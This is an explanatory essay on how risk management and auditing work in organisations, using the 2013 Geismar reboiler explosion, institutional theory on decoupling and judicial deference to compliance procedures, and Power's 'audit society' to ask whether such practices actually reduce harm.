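# How risk management and audit work inside organisations, and whether they reduce risk

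## What risk management and audit consist of, and how they spread

Risk management in an organisation is the routine work of listing what could go wrong, judging how much each item matters, deciding what to do about it and checking later that somebody did it. In an audit, an auditor checks an organisation's records, systems or claims and reports the result to someone who relies on it, such as a shareholder or a regulator. Banks, hospitals, universities and chemical plants all do both.

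A primary risk is the possible harm that an activity is supposed to keep in check, such as an explosion or a bank failure. Internal control means the rules, checks and reporting lines by which an organisation monitors its own conduct. Its apparent purpose is to keep primary risks small.

### One hazard, twelve years of paperwork

The Williams olefins plant in Geismar, Louisiana, makes ethylene and propylene for plastics. Two reboilers heated one of its distillation columns. These are large vessels in which hot water runs through tubes and boils the liquid propane around them. In the original 1967 design, both reboilers ran all the time, and open pipes connected them to a pressure relief valve on top of the column. But the tubes fouled, and cleaning them meant shutting down the column. So in 2001 Williams fitted valves that let operators run one reboiler and keep the other on standby.

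The new valves created a hazard. When the standby reboiler's valves were shut, it had no open path to the relief valve. If liquid propane got inside and someone turned on the hot water, the propane would expand with nowhere to go. *Williams Geismar Olefins Plant Reboiler Rupture and Fire* (2016) reconstructs what the company did about this. The report is by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and cannot punish anyone.

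People have to notice a hazard before they can manage it. OSHA's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, a rule of the federal workplace safety agency, requires a plant to consider the safety effects of a change like this one before making it. It also requires a process hazard analysis, in which a team works through what could go wrong, and a review of that analysis at least every five years. Williams began reviewing the new valves in March 2001, when the plant was already using them. Managers from six departments ticked "yes", "no" or "n/a" on a checklist, and none of them spotted the danger of overpressure. In a hazard analysis the same year, the team considered what would happen if the valves were shut at the wrong time and concluded that the result would be a minor process upset.

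The 2006 team did better, writing that the reboilers might lack sufficient pressure relief and recommending that at least one valve on each be locked open. Many organisations record hazards like this in a risk register, a table with a row for every hazard and columns for its score, its control (whatever is supposed to prevent or limit the harm), its owner (the person answerable for the control) and its status. At Geismar, the hazard analysis worksheets and a list of action items together served as the register. The chosen control was a car seal, a device that locks a valve in position.

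In 2008 an outside engineering firm found the same problem, and its engineer emailed a Williams project engineer about it. Williams opened no new action item because the 2006 plan already covered the matter. Williams marked the 2006 item "Complete" in January 2010, but workers had sealed open a valve only on the running reboiler. The standby reboiler, which was the dangerous one, had no seal and no relief valve of its own. Closing an item at Geismar only required telling the coordinator who kept the list.

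Scores usually combine two judgements, how bad an event would be and how likely it is. In the 2011 hazard analysis the team gave a burst reboiler a high severity and called the likelihood "improbable". That second judgement leaned on the control. Industry guidance that the CSB cites assumes that a car seal fails one time in ten when needed, and a relief valve one time in a hundred. Suppose, purely for illustration, that someone heats a closed-off, propane-filled reboiler once every ten years, and that the vessel bursts whenever its protection fails:

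- with a relief valve, 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 bursts a year, or one in a thousand years;
- with a car seal, 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 bursts a year, or one in a century;
- with neither, one burst every ten years.

The 2011 team assumed that both seals on the list were in place, and nobody checked the reboilers themselves. The team therefore scored the standby reboiler as if it had a seal, when it had none. In May 2012 the employee who kept the engineering drawings pointed out by email that the seal list covered only the reboiler in service. Managers approved the item as complete anyway.

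The largest items in a register are normally summarised for senior managers and then for the board of directors. The CSB found that Geismar did not effectively track indicators of this kind before the accident, and that doing so could have shown how long hazard analysis actions were taking (three and a half years, for this one). The CSB is probably right about the delay, but a report of overdue items would have shown no problem after January 2010.

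Internal auditors work for the organisation but ideally report to the board, not to the managers whose work they check. The nearest equivalent in OSHA's process safety rule is a compliance audit. At least every three years, employers must certify that they have checked whether their procedures are adequate and followed. At least one person who knows the process must take part, and that person can be an employee. The CSB regards these audits as a test of basic compliance. Judging the quality of the work would require reviewing years of completed forms and action lists.

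On 13 June 2013 the water flow through the running reboiler dropped. A supervisor went to find the cause. The CSB concluded that the supervisor probably opened the hot water valves on the standby reboiler, which by then contained liquid propane. The standby reboiler burst about three minutes later. Two employees died and 167 people reported injuries.

The remaining step in the usual sequence, the outside check, came afterwards. A third-party auditor belongs to neither the audited organisation nor the regulator. CSB's *Status Change Summary* records an October 2016 recommendation that an independent third party carry out process safety audits at the plant. The board later closed the recommendation as acceptably met. Williams had meanwhile put a relief valve on each reboiler.

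### Audit, inspection and evaluation

People use "inspection", "audit" and "evaluation" loosely, but the differences matter in this report. An inspector looks at the thing itself, while an auditor mainly looks at records and systems to see whether they support the organisation's claims. An evaluator asks whether a programme produced the results it was meant to. At Geismar, an inspector would have looked for the seal on the standby reboiler, and an auditor might have looked for the entry that recorded it. An evaluator would have asked whether plants with hazard analyses have fewer explosions than plants without them.

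*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) describes a clearer example from American meat plants. Government inspectors traditionally examined carcasses by sight and smell, a method nicknamed "poke and sniff" that is poor at finding microbes. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture began requiring each plant to identify the points in its process where contamination could get in, set limits for those points, monitor them and keep records. Officials then reviewed the plans and records, which is closer to auditing. They also kept the right to take samples and make their own measurements, so one agency may well inspect and audit on the same visit. Finding out whether fewer people fell ill as a result requires evaluation, because neither clean carcasses nor complete records can show that.

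### How the practices spread

The Geismar paperwork originated in the response to a 1984 accident at a Union Carbide chemical plant in Bhopal, India, that killed more than 2,000 people. American regulators began looking for new ways to prevent chemical accidents, and in 1990 Congress ordered a rule. OSHA (1992) published it on 24 February 1992, and it took effect on 26 May. In 1996 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a similar rule to protect the public outside the plants.

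Both rules are examples of management-based regulation, which requires firms to plan and run their own risk controls. Coglianese and Lazer contrast it with two older kinds of rule. A technology standard prescribes equipment, such as a relief valve on every pressure vessel. A performance standard sets a result, such as a ceiling on emissions, and lets the firm choose the method. A management-based rule applies earlier, at the planning stage. Some of these rules require only planning. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals, for example, requires firms to write plans for using less of them but not to carry out the plans.

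In Britain the growth started with auditing. In 1983 Parliament passed the act that created the National Audit Office, which examines central government spending. The Audit Commission, which oversaw the auditing of local councils, began work the same year. Over the following two decades the state sold off utilities and set up agencies to regulate them. Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics (LSE), called the result "the audit explosion". According to the summary in LSE's *Reforming auditing and risk management to improve governance*, he traced it to a shift from direct government towards oversight through regulators and organisations' self-control.

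Risk management became a common term later. In *The Risk Management of Everything*, Power (2004) describes clearing out twenty years of back issues of two accountancy magazines. Articles on financial reporting stood out in the 1980s and articles on auditing in the 1990s, while risk management appeared regularly only from about the middle of that decade. Power admits that this is an impression, not a count, but the collapse of Barings, a London merchant bank, in February 1995 fits that timing. The bank collapsed under the losses of one trader in Singapore, who could hide his losses because he also ran the office that recorded and settled the trades.

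The other event was Shell's attempt to sink the Brent Spar, a disused oil storage buoy, in the Atlantic. Shell had calculated that disposal at sea would do the least environmental harm. Campaigners organised a boycott of its petrol stations, which was most effective in Germany, and Shell lost money and gave up the plan. Whether or not its calculation was right, Shell had lost legitimacy, meaning that the people whose support it needed no longer generally accepted it as proper and responsible. Power dates reputation management as a distinct business practice from this episode.

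In 1992 COSO, a committee of accounting and finance associations in the United States, published a framework for internal control that included risk assessment as one component. In 1999 the Turnbull guidance asked the boards of companies listed in London to review their internal controls over all risks, not only financial ones. The guidance soon influenced schools, universities, hospitals and charities as well, although it was not written for them.

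After the American energy company Enron was found to have published false accounts, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 404 requires managers of listed companies to assess their own controls over financial reporting, and requires the larger companies' outside auditors to give an opinion on those controls. This was a change for auditors, who had long studied a client's controls in private to decide how much further testing to do, but had been reluctant to vouch for them publicly because of the liability. Power relays a report from a spring 2004 seminar that the American securities regulator expected about a fifth of the new opinions to contain qualifications.

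Bank supervisors took a similar approach in the Basel 2 agreement of 2004, which set out how much capital banks must hold against losses. It let large banks use their own risk models for part of the calculation and added a capital charge for operational risk, meaning losses from failed processes, people or systems (Barings is the standard example). In 2009 the International Organization for Standardization published ISO 31000, a general guide to risk management for organisations of any size in any line of work. By 2018, when it revised the guide, organisations as different as hospitals and refineries could describe their risks in much the same terms.

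### The ordinary case for all this

The usual explanation for this spread is that the practices are useful. Large organisations do dangerous and complicated things, and no single person in them can see the whole. At Geismar, the explosion came twelve years after the new valves were installed. Over that length of time, people in an organisation rely mostly on written records to know what was done before. Clear duties and checks by a second person also matter. At Barings, giving the trading and the record-keeping to different people would have made the losses far harder to hide.

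There is also a case for making such work compulsory. Coglianese and Lazer start from the point that a firm usually knows its hazards better than any official does. The government can prescribe equipment where firms all work in roughly the same way, and it can set a limit on the harm where it can measure that harm cheaply. Chemical plants fit neither description well, because they differ greatly and catastrophic explosions are too rare for a year's count to reveal much about one site. Requiring firms to study their own risks is then a sensible choice, and it can uncover problems that managers would never have paid to look for. Coglianese and Lazer call these benefits potential, since they depend on whether the regulator can get firms to take the public's interests seriously in their plans and then to act on the plans.

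Even Geismar partly supports this case. The 2006 analysis identified the hazard seven years before anyone died, and a working seal on the standby reboiler would have let the pressure escape. The CSB advised doing the procedures properly, with checks in the field, and did not suggest doing fewer of them.

Power is less convinced that usefulness explains the growth. Power argues that people in rich countries are much safer from natural dangers than they used to be, and that although industry has created new dangers, the biggest change is in how much the public expects organisations to control. On this account, a good deal of risk management protects the organisation from blame. That may be true, but an organisation's motive for adopting a practice doesn't settle whether it works. Hazard analysis adopted to placate a regulator could still prevent an explosion, and an accident can still happen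 where engineers took the analysis seriously, for example because they left a valve shut.

Under rules the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued in 2024, plants that had reported accidents had to obtain third-party audits, according to AIHA (2026), an association of workplace health specialists. In February 2026 the agency proposed to abolish that requirement, or to confine it to plants with two accidents in five years and perhaps phase it out later. The audits are a small part of a wider package of changes, which EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) justifies by the lack of specific data showing that the current standards have reduced accidental releases or would do so. It puts the total saving at roughly $235 million to $240 million a year, of which $2 million to $7.5 million would come from the audit changes. In August the law firm Spencer Fane, in *EPA Proposes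 Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), expected a final rule before the end of the year.

A lack of data showing that audits prevent accidents is not evidence that they don't. But it is awkward that a regulator can still argue that such data are lacking after more than thirty years of compulsory hazard analysis in the American chemical industry. When do these practices reduce harm, and when do they mainly show that someone is in charge?

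## Why organisations adopt procedures that bring approval, and how the law comes to accept them

In *Institutionalized Organizations*, the Stanford sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan (1977) argued that formal procedures also win an organisation support from outside, and can do so whether or not they work. Most scholars of organisations in the 1970s assumed that a company has rules, departments and reporting lines because these help it coordinate its work. But researchers kept finding that people break the rules, that managers don't carry out decisions, and that inspection systems are often too vague to coordinate anything. Meyer and Rowan used outside support to explain why nearly every organisation has so many formal procedures when they control so little of the work. Much of the later scepticism about risk management builds on their argument.

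### Meyer and Rowan's argument

Meyer and Rowan argue that, over time, people come to regard certain structures as the rational way to do things. They believe, for example, that a big employer should have a personnel department and a factory should have a safety programme. Laws, professional training and the courts' ideas of negligence all reinforce such beliefs. Meyer and Rowan call them "myths", which is slightly misleading, since the beliefs may be true. By this they mean that people take the structures for granted without checking their effect on results.

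Organisations then adopt these structures because doing so earns legitimacy, which brings money, staff and some protection from lawsuits. In one of the paper's examples, once safety has become a public issue with its own laws and professionals, an organisation needs safety rules, a safety department and a safety programme. It needs No Smoking signs "regardless of their enforcement", because without them someone can accuse it of negligence or the state can close the building. Another example is the economic forecast that nobody reads or believes. If a plan fails, managers can still use the forecast to show investors that they followed a prudent procedure. A risk register can serve the same purpose.

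These procedures can cause trouble in daily work. They are general, so a standard medical treatment may make little sense for a particular patient. They also take time and money, and different outside groups may make conflicting demands. An organisation could refuse the procedures, but it would lose support. It could follow them rigidly and cut itself off from outsiders, but it would soon have trouble dealing with anyone it depends on. It could also admit that its procedures don't fit the work, or promise to reform them, but either way it would be conceding that its present arrangements are unsound.

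According to Meyer and Rowan, organisations mostly deal with this by decoupling, which means keeping the procedures but letting people do the work as they see fit. Managers hand tasks to professionals and don't look closely. They define goals by activity, so that hospitals "treat, not cure, patients", and they avoid collecting the figures that would show the difference. They also keep inspection to a minimum or turn it into a ceremony, because a serious inspection would document the inconsistencies between the procedures and the work.

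Such an organisation avoids chaos through what Meyer and Rowan call the logic of confidence and good faith. Everyone assumes that everyone else is doing their job properly, and acts on that assumption. People avoid looking into each other's work, stay discreet about what they do see and overlook oddities. Outsiders such as accreditation bodies, trustees and government agencies join in by accepting credentials at face value, which is more comfortable for them than inspecting.

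The coordinator at the Geismar plant who closed safety actions on a colleague's word need not have been covering anything up, since most offices rely on this kind of trust every day. Meyer and Rowan say that this sort of confidence is "in no way fraudulent", and that staff who believe in an organisation often cooperate informally to make things work despite the procedures.

They thought the argument applied more to some organisations than to others. A buyer can examine a car and a court can find it defective, so carmakers have to pay attention to what they produce. A school's results are much harder to judge, so it depends more on having the right curriculum and certified teachers. A chemical plant's customers can test its ethylene, but they can't test how likely the plant is to explode. So a firm whose products are easy to judge could still depend on having the right procedures for managing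 safety risks.

Meyer and Rowan did not make that last point. Their paper is a theoretical argument with illustrations, and they collected no new data for it. They also declined to say whether decoupled organisations serve society better or worse.

### Why organisations grow alike

In a 1983 article, *The Iron Cage Revisited*, Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked why organisations in the same line of work become so similar. They described three pressures towards similarity.

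Coercive pressure comes from those an organisation depends on, above all the state, as with OSHA's rule on hazard analysis. Mimetic pressure is the pressure to imitate others when nobody knows what works best. A bank's directors, for example, may appoint a chief risk officer because a respected competitor has one. Normative pressure comes from the professions. Risk managers who took similar courses and learned the same international standard bring similar risk registers and scoring grids to each new employer.

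These pressures are hard to separate in practice. A hospital may keep a risk register because its regulator asked for one, because the hospital across town had one, and because its new risk manager had always used one. Practices also spread because they are useful, so organisations that look alike were not necessarily seeking approval.

Tolbert and Zucker (1994), in *Institutional Analyses of Organizations*, make this objection from within the field. They argue that resource dependence theory already explains why organisations facing similar outsiders end up with similar structures. Under that theory, organisations do what the people who control their resources want. They suggest that the theory of myths may add little to this except "a theory of organization-level ingratiation". They also describe a sensible kind of copying. Inventing a procedure is expensive and adopting a bad one can be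 worse, so a careful organisation watches how a procedure turns out for others like it before deciding whether to adopt it.

So in principle we can tell the two apart by checking whether the imitators looked at results before they copied. They probably could have done so with a new accounting system. But a new committee for preventing rare disasters may have no results to look at for decades, so organisations that copy one are mostly relying on reputation.

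### Two kinds of decoupling

Meyer and Rowan were mainly thinking of procedures that people don't follow. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, call this policy-practice decoupling, and argue that there is also means-ends decoupling, in which people follow the procedure faithfully but it doesn't bring about the intended result. They expect this second kind to matter more over time, because outsiders increasingly press organisations to do what their policies promise.

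Suppose a warehouse company requires every forklift driver to take a two-hour safety course each year. In the busy season the supervisors can't spare the drivers, so they pass round the attendance sheet and everyone signs it. Head office records 100% completion. This is policy-practice decoupling, and the training file would not reveal it. The forklifts' logs would, because they would show the forklifts moving pallets while the drivers were supposedly in class. An unannounced visitor would find an empty room, and some drivers would probably admit the truth in a confidential interview.

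Now suppose a new manager makes everybody attend. The drivers pass the test and drive as the instructor taught them, but collisions continue at the same rate because most of them happen at corners where tall racks hide people on foot. This is means-ends decoupling, and checking attendance more carefully will never reveal it. Somebody has to compare the number of collisions with the number that would have happened without the course.

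The training file looks the same in both cases, and it would look the same again if the course worked:

| What happens | Training file | Forklift logs during class hours | Collisions, compared with untrained sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers skip the course | Complete | Forklifts moving | No fewer |
| Drivers take the course and it doesn't help | Complete | Forklifts parked | No fewer |
| Drivers take the course and it helps | Complete | Forklifts parked | Fewer |

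The comparison in the last column needs more data than one warehouse can provide in a year. Suppose each warehouse has four collisions a year and a good course would cut this to three. A count that averages four varies by about two from year to year by chance (the square root of four), so a single warehouse could not show the effect. But suppose the company picked 50 of its 100 warehouses by lottery and trained the drivers only there. If the course worked that well, the company would expect about 150 collisions a year at those sites and 200 at the others. Chance variation in the difference is about 19 (the square root of 350), so a gap of 50 would be good evidence that the course works, and no gap would be good evidence against an effect of that size.

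The company would still need to know whether the drivers had attended. If they had skipped the course, the collision figures would also show no gap, and the company might scrap training that would have worked.

Both kinds of decoupling occurred at Geismar. An action was marked complete even though it left the standby reboiler without a seal, and managers filled in a checklist without spotting the danger.

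The forklift supervisors in the example acted knowingly, but a gap between policy and practice can also open without anyone planning it. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, studied 17 multinational companies through 359 interviews with people inside and outside them. Firms under identical pressure separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Some managers did it deliberately, especially where outsiders knew much less than they did. Elsewhere the gap emerged as managers muddled through conflicting demands, and an auditor looking only for deliberate deception would miss such cases.

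### How company procedures become evidence in court

Organisations can win outsiders' approval by adopting procedures that look proper. Lauren Edelman, who taught law and sociology at Berkeley, argued that organisations also influence what the law treats as proper. She studied employment discrimination in the United States, but the same could happen wherever a law sets a broad duty and lets firms choose how to meet it, as management-based regulation does.

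Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned employers from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, summarising a 1992 article by Edelman, explains that the act did not clearly define discrimination, so employers had to work out for themselves what compliance meant. The act did not require them to open an equal opportunity office or create a procedure for employees' complaints, but many did both.

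In an earlier study, *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance* (1990), Edelman traced the personnel practices of 52 organisations over time, using event-history analysis to estimate what made an organisation more or less likely to adopt a practice at a given moment. Edelman concluded that the civil rights laws of the 1960s had made arbitrary treatment of employees look illegitimate, and that formal protections spread in response. The sample is small, but the result is hard to explain if firms adopt procedures only to coordinate work.

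*The Sorry State of Civil Rights* (Dobbin, 2018), a review of Edelman's later book *Working Law*, describes how the process continued. Personnel managers and diversity consultants exaggerated the legal danger, which helped them persuade executives to buy compliance measures. When employees sued, the employers' lawyers pointed to those measures. Judges at first mentioned grievance procedures in occasional decisions, and later treated them as relevant. In two decisions in 1998, the Supreme Court accepted such procedures as part of a defence against some harassment claims, which gave employers without one a strong legal reason to set one up.

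Edelman called this legal endogeneity: the meaning of the law comes partly from the organisations that the law is supposed to regulate.

### The data on judicial deference

Edelman and several colleagues tested the theory on a random sample of 1,024 opinions that federal district and circuit courts issued between 1965 and 1999. (District courts hear cases first, and circuit courts hear appeals.) According to *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015), the researchers searched a legal database for discrimination decisions, put more than 51,000 of them in date order and took every fiftieth. Law students, each with at least 100 hours of training, recorded how the judge had treated 45 types of company structure, such as anti-harassment policies and employee handbooks.

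The researchers counted a judge as deferring when the judge used a structure as evidence that the employer had not discriminated, without properly examining whether the structure was any good. They distinguished three versions of this, and their examples matter because the results depend so heavily on the definition.

In some opinions the judge never asks whether the procedure works. In a 1984 case against a Michigan hospital, the appeals court faulted a dismissed employee for not using the grievance procedure, even though the personnel director had told him it would be "useless". In other opinions the judge calls the procedure adequate but recites facts that suggest it was not. In 1988 a court accepted a telephone company's rating system for choosing whom to lay off, although the company had changed the system after using it and had marked the employee far too low on one criterion.

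Oddly, some judges admit that a procedure is defective and rely on it anyway. In a case from 2000, a woman was supposed to report harassment to her immediate supervisor, the person she said had harassed her. The court acknowledged this and still ruled for the employer, saying that "any reasonable policy will do".

A judge who examined the procedure even briefly did not count as deferring, whatever the ruling. In a 1986 case, for example, a power company said its rule against employing relatives had prevented it from promoting a woman. The court found that the company had often ignored the rule for men whose wives worked there, and the woman won.

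In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) found that judges' deference to organisational structures increased over time. District court judges deferred to at least one structure in 20% to 30% of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s, and in more than 35% by 1999. Circuit court judges showed no deference before 1980, but deferred in almost 30% of opinions by the mid-1990s. Deference was most likely when the employee had little power and when the judge had to rule on something nobody could observe, such as the employer's intentions. A safety regulator is in a rather similar position, because it can't observe the probability of an explosion.

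Krieger and colleagues then asked how deference was related to who won. Employees won at least something in 43% of the cases. For each structure that the judge deferred to, the employee's odds of winning (the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing) were about a third of what they would otherwise have been. An even chance of winning would therefore drop to about 25%. If the judge had instead examined the structure and found it adequate, the chance would have dropped to about 23%. A structure that the judge deferred to without examining it therefore helped the employer almost as much as one that the judge had examined and approved.

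Krieger and colleagues admit that written opinions can't show whether deference caused these defeats. A judge might have decided for the employer on other grounds and mentioned the company's policies afterwards to make the opinion look tidier. But they offer several checks. The link between deference and employees' defeats held when they allowed for judges' political leanings, and it was stronger among liberal judges, who otherwise favoured employees more. It also held when they compared opinions by the same judge, and in a subset of 450 rulings on employers' requests to end a case without a trial. At that stage the law forbids judges to draw inferences against the employee, so a judge who understood what deference involved should have avoided it.

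These checks make it less likely that conservative judges were just looking for an excuse. They don't address the simpler possibility that the employees in those cases had weaker evidence. A judge who faces a weak claim has less reason to examine the employer's grievance procedure closely, and the employee would probably have lost anyway. The analysis controls for the type of claim, the court, the year and various facts about the employee, but it has no measure of the strength of the evidence. So the effect of deference itself could be a good deal smaller than the odds suggest.

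Krieger and colleagues reply that their theory doesn't depend on the direction of cause. If employers see that firms with unexamined procedures keep winning, they will keep building such procedures, whatever the judges were thinking. That seems right, at least about incentives. The increase in deference doesn't depend on this dispute either, since it comes from counting opinions. But the data end in 1999 and leave out the many disputes that end before a judge writes an opinion.

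### Does the theory apply beyond discrimination law?

According to Dobbin, other researchers have used the theory to study insider trading, prison rape and restaurant hygiene. In his own example, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, companies proposed new ethics codes, regulators endorsed them, and consultants then wrote standard codes with no means of enforcement. This is a fair example of the mechanism, but ethics codes were only one part of the act, so the example can't be used to judge all of it.

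Even within discrimination law, some procedures did help. Krieger and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly that compared several kinds of programme. The number of women and minority managers rose when companies set concrete goals for hiring and promotion and someone held the companies accountable for meeting them. Diversity training, diversity evaluations and networking programmes did little. A judge who treats all these programmes alike will therefore misjudge some of them, as will a critic who dismisses them all as symbolic.

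### Could anything prove Meyer and Rowan wrong?

This theory could be used to explain any outcome, in which case no evidence would count against it. A supporter can say that a procedure was a practical tool if it works, and that the organisation adopted it for legitimacy if it doesn't.

Meyer and Rowan made several predictions that could be tested. They predicted that organisations would take up newly fashionable structures even without evidence that these work, and even if their own size and technology stayed the same. Organisations with the accepted structures would survive longer than similar ones without them. Banks would lend more to firms that attached economic projections to their plans, especially in countries where such projections are customary. For risk management, one could add that firms should adopt procedures more in response to fashion and legal pressure than to their own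 hazards. If the most dangerous plants adopted hazard analysis first and dropped the versions that failed, that would be evidence against the theory.

Tolbert and Zucker make two criticisms that are harder to answer. The first is that in 1994 researchers still had no standard way to measure how firmly a structure was established, so they could each find what they were looking for. The second is that the original paper contradicts itself. If people take a structure for granted as effective and necessary, it should shape what they do. But decoupling requires the people inside the organisation to know, at some level, that the structure is for show, which is hard to reconcile with taking it for granted.

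One answer is that these are different people. Parents may take a school's official curriculum for granted while the teachers quietly teach something else. This saves the argument but brings it closer to the simpler theory that organisations try to please those they depend on. The simpler theory may be enough for risk management, since it already predicts that a firm will produce the documents its regulator asks for, and that those documents will match the firm's work only as far as the regulator can check.

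### When a procedure for show becomes real

Organisations sometimes adopt a policy for show and ignore it, but later begin to follow it. Researchers call this "recoupling".

In a study published in 2010, András Tilcsik described a government agency in a formerly communist country that had adopted a modern, formula-based budgeting method largely for appearances. Officials went on dividing up the money by their own judgement. To keep up the appearance, however, the agency had to hire people who could operate the method, and these newcomers believed in it. As older officials left and the newcomers gained influence, the agency began to allocate money the way it had officially claimed to all along.

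A company might hire a safety officer to satisfy an insurer and get someone who cares about making the equipment safe. That person would need some power to make a difference, though. According to Krieger and colleagues, employers often create equal opportunity offices without giving them any real authority to change things.

For his 2010 study, Tim Hallett spent about two years observing an urban elementary school in the United States. Accountability had been official policy there, but teachers ran their classrooms much as they liked. A new principal began to enforce the policy by monitoring them closely. The teachers lost routines they had relied on, no longer knew what the school expected of them, and fought back. In Bromley and Powell's terms, the principal narrowed the gap between policy and practice, but this does not by itself show that pupils learned more.

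Two case studies can show that recoupling happens, but not how often. Albiston (2019), in *Structure, Agency, and Working Law*, says that one question Edelman's book leaves for future research is under what conditions symbolic structures might be effective. Albiston was one of Edelman's co-authors on the 2011 study of judges, so the question isn't hostile. Wijen (2015), in *Coupling, Not Decoupling, Should Be Institutional Theory’s Mantra*, likewise wants researchers to concentrate on what connects procedures to results. Such research would be more useful to anyone writing a safety rule than another demonstration that procedures can fail to produce results.

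### Is approval worth having for its own sake?

An organisation that loses its legitimacy may lose the ability to do anything useful. A hospital without a licence can't treat patients, however good its surgeons are. Meyer and Rowan also suggest that procedures adopted for approval can bind staff to act in good faith, which might make an organisation more effective in the long run. That is plausible for a school but less reassuring at a chemical plant, where staff may leave a valve unchecked because they assume their colleagues have acted in good faith.

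Krieger and colleagues describe experiments, published by Cheryl Kaiser and co-authors in 2013, in which participants read descriptions of imaginary companies. When a description mentioned diversity programmes, white and male participants judged the company's procedures fairer to minorities and women, even when the description included facts showing that the company had disadvantaged those groups. The experiments did not test whether safety programmes have a similar effect on inspectors. If they do, a programme that exists only on paper could be worse than none, because it would make inspectors less likely to check.

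## How work is reshaped so that it can be audited

British governments greatly expanded the auditing of public services from the 1980s onwards. In a 1994 essay and a 1997 book, both called *The Audit Society*, Michael Power concluded that this audit explosion probably wouldn't make the services more transparent, and that it often changed the work in ways nobody had intended.

### Why audit grew

One of the three causes Power gives is the reform of public management. Governments that wanted to spend less and run services more like businesses gave local managers more independence, and then needed a way to keep central control. Audits let them check a service without running it. *In checking, we trust* (Times Higher Education, 1997), a review of Power's book by the political scientist Vernon Bogdanor, quotes Power's remark that the reformers claimed to speak for taxpayers and consumers against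 "cosy cultures of professional self-regulation".

Another cause is that the public and politicians increasingly expected hospitals, schools and police forces to account for what they did. The last cause is quality assurance, which came from manufacturing. A factory that practises it writes down how it makes its products and keeps records showing that staff followed the instructions, so a certifier can check the records without testing the products. Regulators took up a similar idea when they began to rely on organisations' own controls, as in the management-based rules for chemical plants. This is a plausible account of British politics, but it doesn't establish how much each cause contributed.

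Power also argues that audits tend to produce comfort more than criticism. Readers of a company's accounts usually see only a short standard statement from the auditor, and can't tell whether the audit was careful. The mere "fact of audit" reduces people's anxiety, according to the 1994 essay, which *There is no such thing as audit society* (Maltby, 2007) discusses at length. Regulators also benefit, because they can point to the audits as evidence of supervision.

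Maltby, of the York Management School, objects that this leaves out the people who would gain from a tougher audit, such as employees and creditors who could have limited their losses if an auditor had warned them. She also mentions a 1997 Ernst & Young audit that found lethal dangers to Nike's workers in Vietnam. Audits can therefore produce serious criticism, but Power's claim is about what they usually do, and we can't tell from one alarming report how many reassuring ones other companies received.

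### Checking the system instead of the work

An organisation that wants to pass an audit has to give the auditor something to check. In Power's account, it does this by organising its work into a cycle in which managers set objectives, choose measures for them, monitor the measures, report the results, and use the report when they set the next objectives.

In *The Tyranny of Transparency*, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern (2000) retells an example from the management scholar Haridimos Tsoukas. Rules introduced in 1993 required British councils to publish 152 performance indicators. One objective was to help elderly people with their meals, and the measure was the number of home helps, the council workers who brought them food. Some elderly people might have preferred a freezer and a microwave, but buying these for them would not have improved a council's score.

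In an invented example, a council with £100,000 a year for supporting people at home could employ ten home helps to look after 80 people in total, or give 200 people frozen meals and the appliances they need to use them. The second option would reach more people, but the council would have to report that it had no home helps.

This example needs some caution because the complaint was a prediction. A newspaper quoted the politician Margaret Hodge making it in September 1992, before the indicators took effect, and Strathern gives no figures on what councils went on to do.

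An auditor at this council could visit some kitchens and ask people whether they were eating properly. It would be cheaper to confirm from the payroll that the council employs ten home helps, and cheaper still to confirm that it has a written procedure for counting them, that a named manager signs off the count and that someone reviews the procedure every year. Power thought that audit in general was moving towards this last approach, control of control, which means checking an organisation's system of self-checking instead of checking its work directly.

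Auditors have good reasons to work like this. They cannot retrace every payment a bank makes. An auditor who knows little chemistry can still check whether a plant reviews its hazards on time, and a good internal system will catch mistakes when no auditor is there. But a mistake near the start of the loop, such as a badly chosen measure, can pass every later check. The records at Geismar could have satisfied this kind of auditor even though the standby reboiler had no seal.

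### When the measures take over

Power describes two ways audits go wrong. In the first, decoupling, the audit stays separate from the work. A university might set up a quality office to write the documents auditors want, while lecturers teach as before. The audit then becomes a ritual that takes up a good deal of staff time. In the second, colonisation, people change their work to suit the measures.

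His best-known example of colonisation is the Research Assessment Exercise. In the 1990s, the public bodies that funded British universities used it to grade research about every four years. Panels of academics judged each department in their discipline, mainly on the quality of selected publications. They also considered its graduate student numbers, its success in winning grants and how convincing its research plans sounded. The grades affected how much money the university received.

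Power argued that this gave academics a reason to teach less and write more, including some who were better suited to teaching. Universities began to compete for prolific researchers, which made research more expensive. Academics shifted from books to articles in prestigious journals. Useful work that no indicator covered, such as organising a conference or reviewing a colleague's manuscript, no longer had any official value.

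Strathern similarly complains that "the language of indicators takes over the language of service". But she doubts that better indicators would solve the problem, because experts depend on trust between colleagues and on knowledge that they can't fully write down. A department's staff may be good at passing on what they know to younger researchers, but the results may take several academic generations to appear. An assessor who reads this year's publications won't see any of that. Staff also take the demand for proof to mean that nobody trusts them.

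Strathern applies the same reasoning to teaching, which was assessed separately. Assessors valued clear presentation, as though students should absorb everything at once. She argues that people may only understand a lecture years later, and that understanding often begins with confusion. This seems true of some lectures, but students can reasonably want one clear enough to understand before the exam.

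Her most interesting evidence is Georgina Born's study of IRCAM, a French institute that develops music software. Many researchers there believed strongly in sharing ideas and did away with formal ownership of inventions. Yet some worked at night so that their colleagues could not watch or interrupt them. Even people who favour openness may need some privacy to get things done. This makes it less likely that academics who dislike scrutiny are simply hiding something, although a study of one unusual institute can't show that research assessment did any harm.

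In *‘Improving ratings’*, Strathern (1997) wrote that audit "has a life of its own that jeopardizes the life it audits". Academics were grading students long before their own work was graded, and she observed that universities, the latest victims of audit practices, were also closely involved in their origins.

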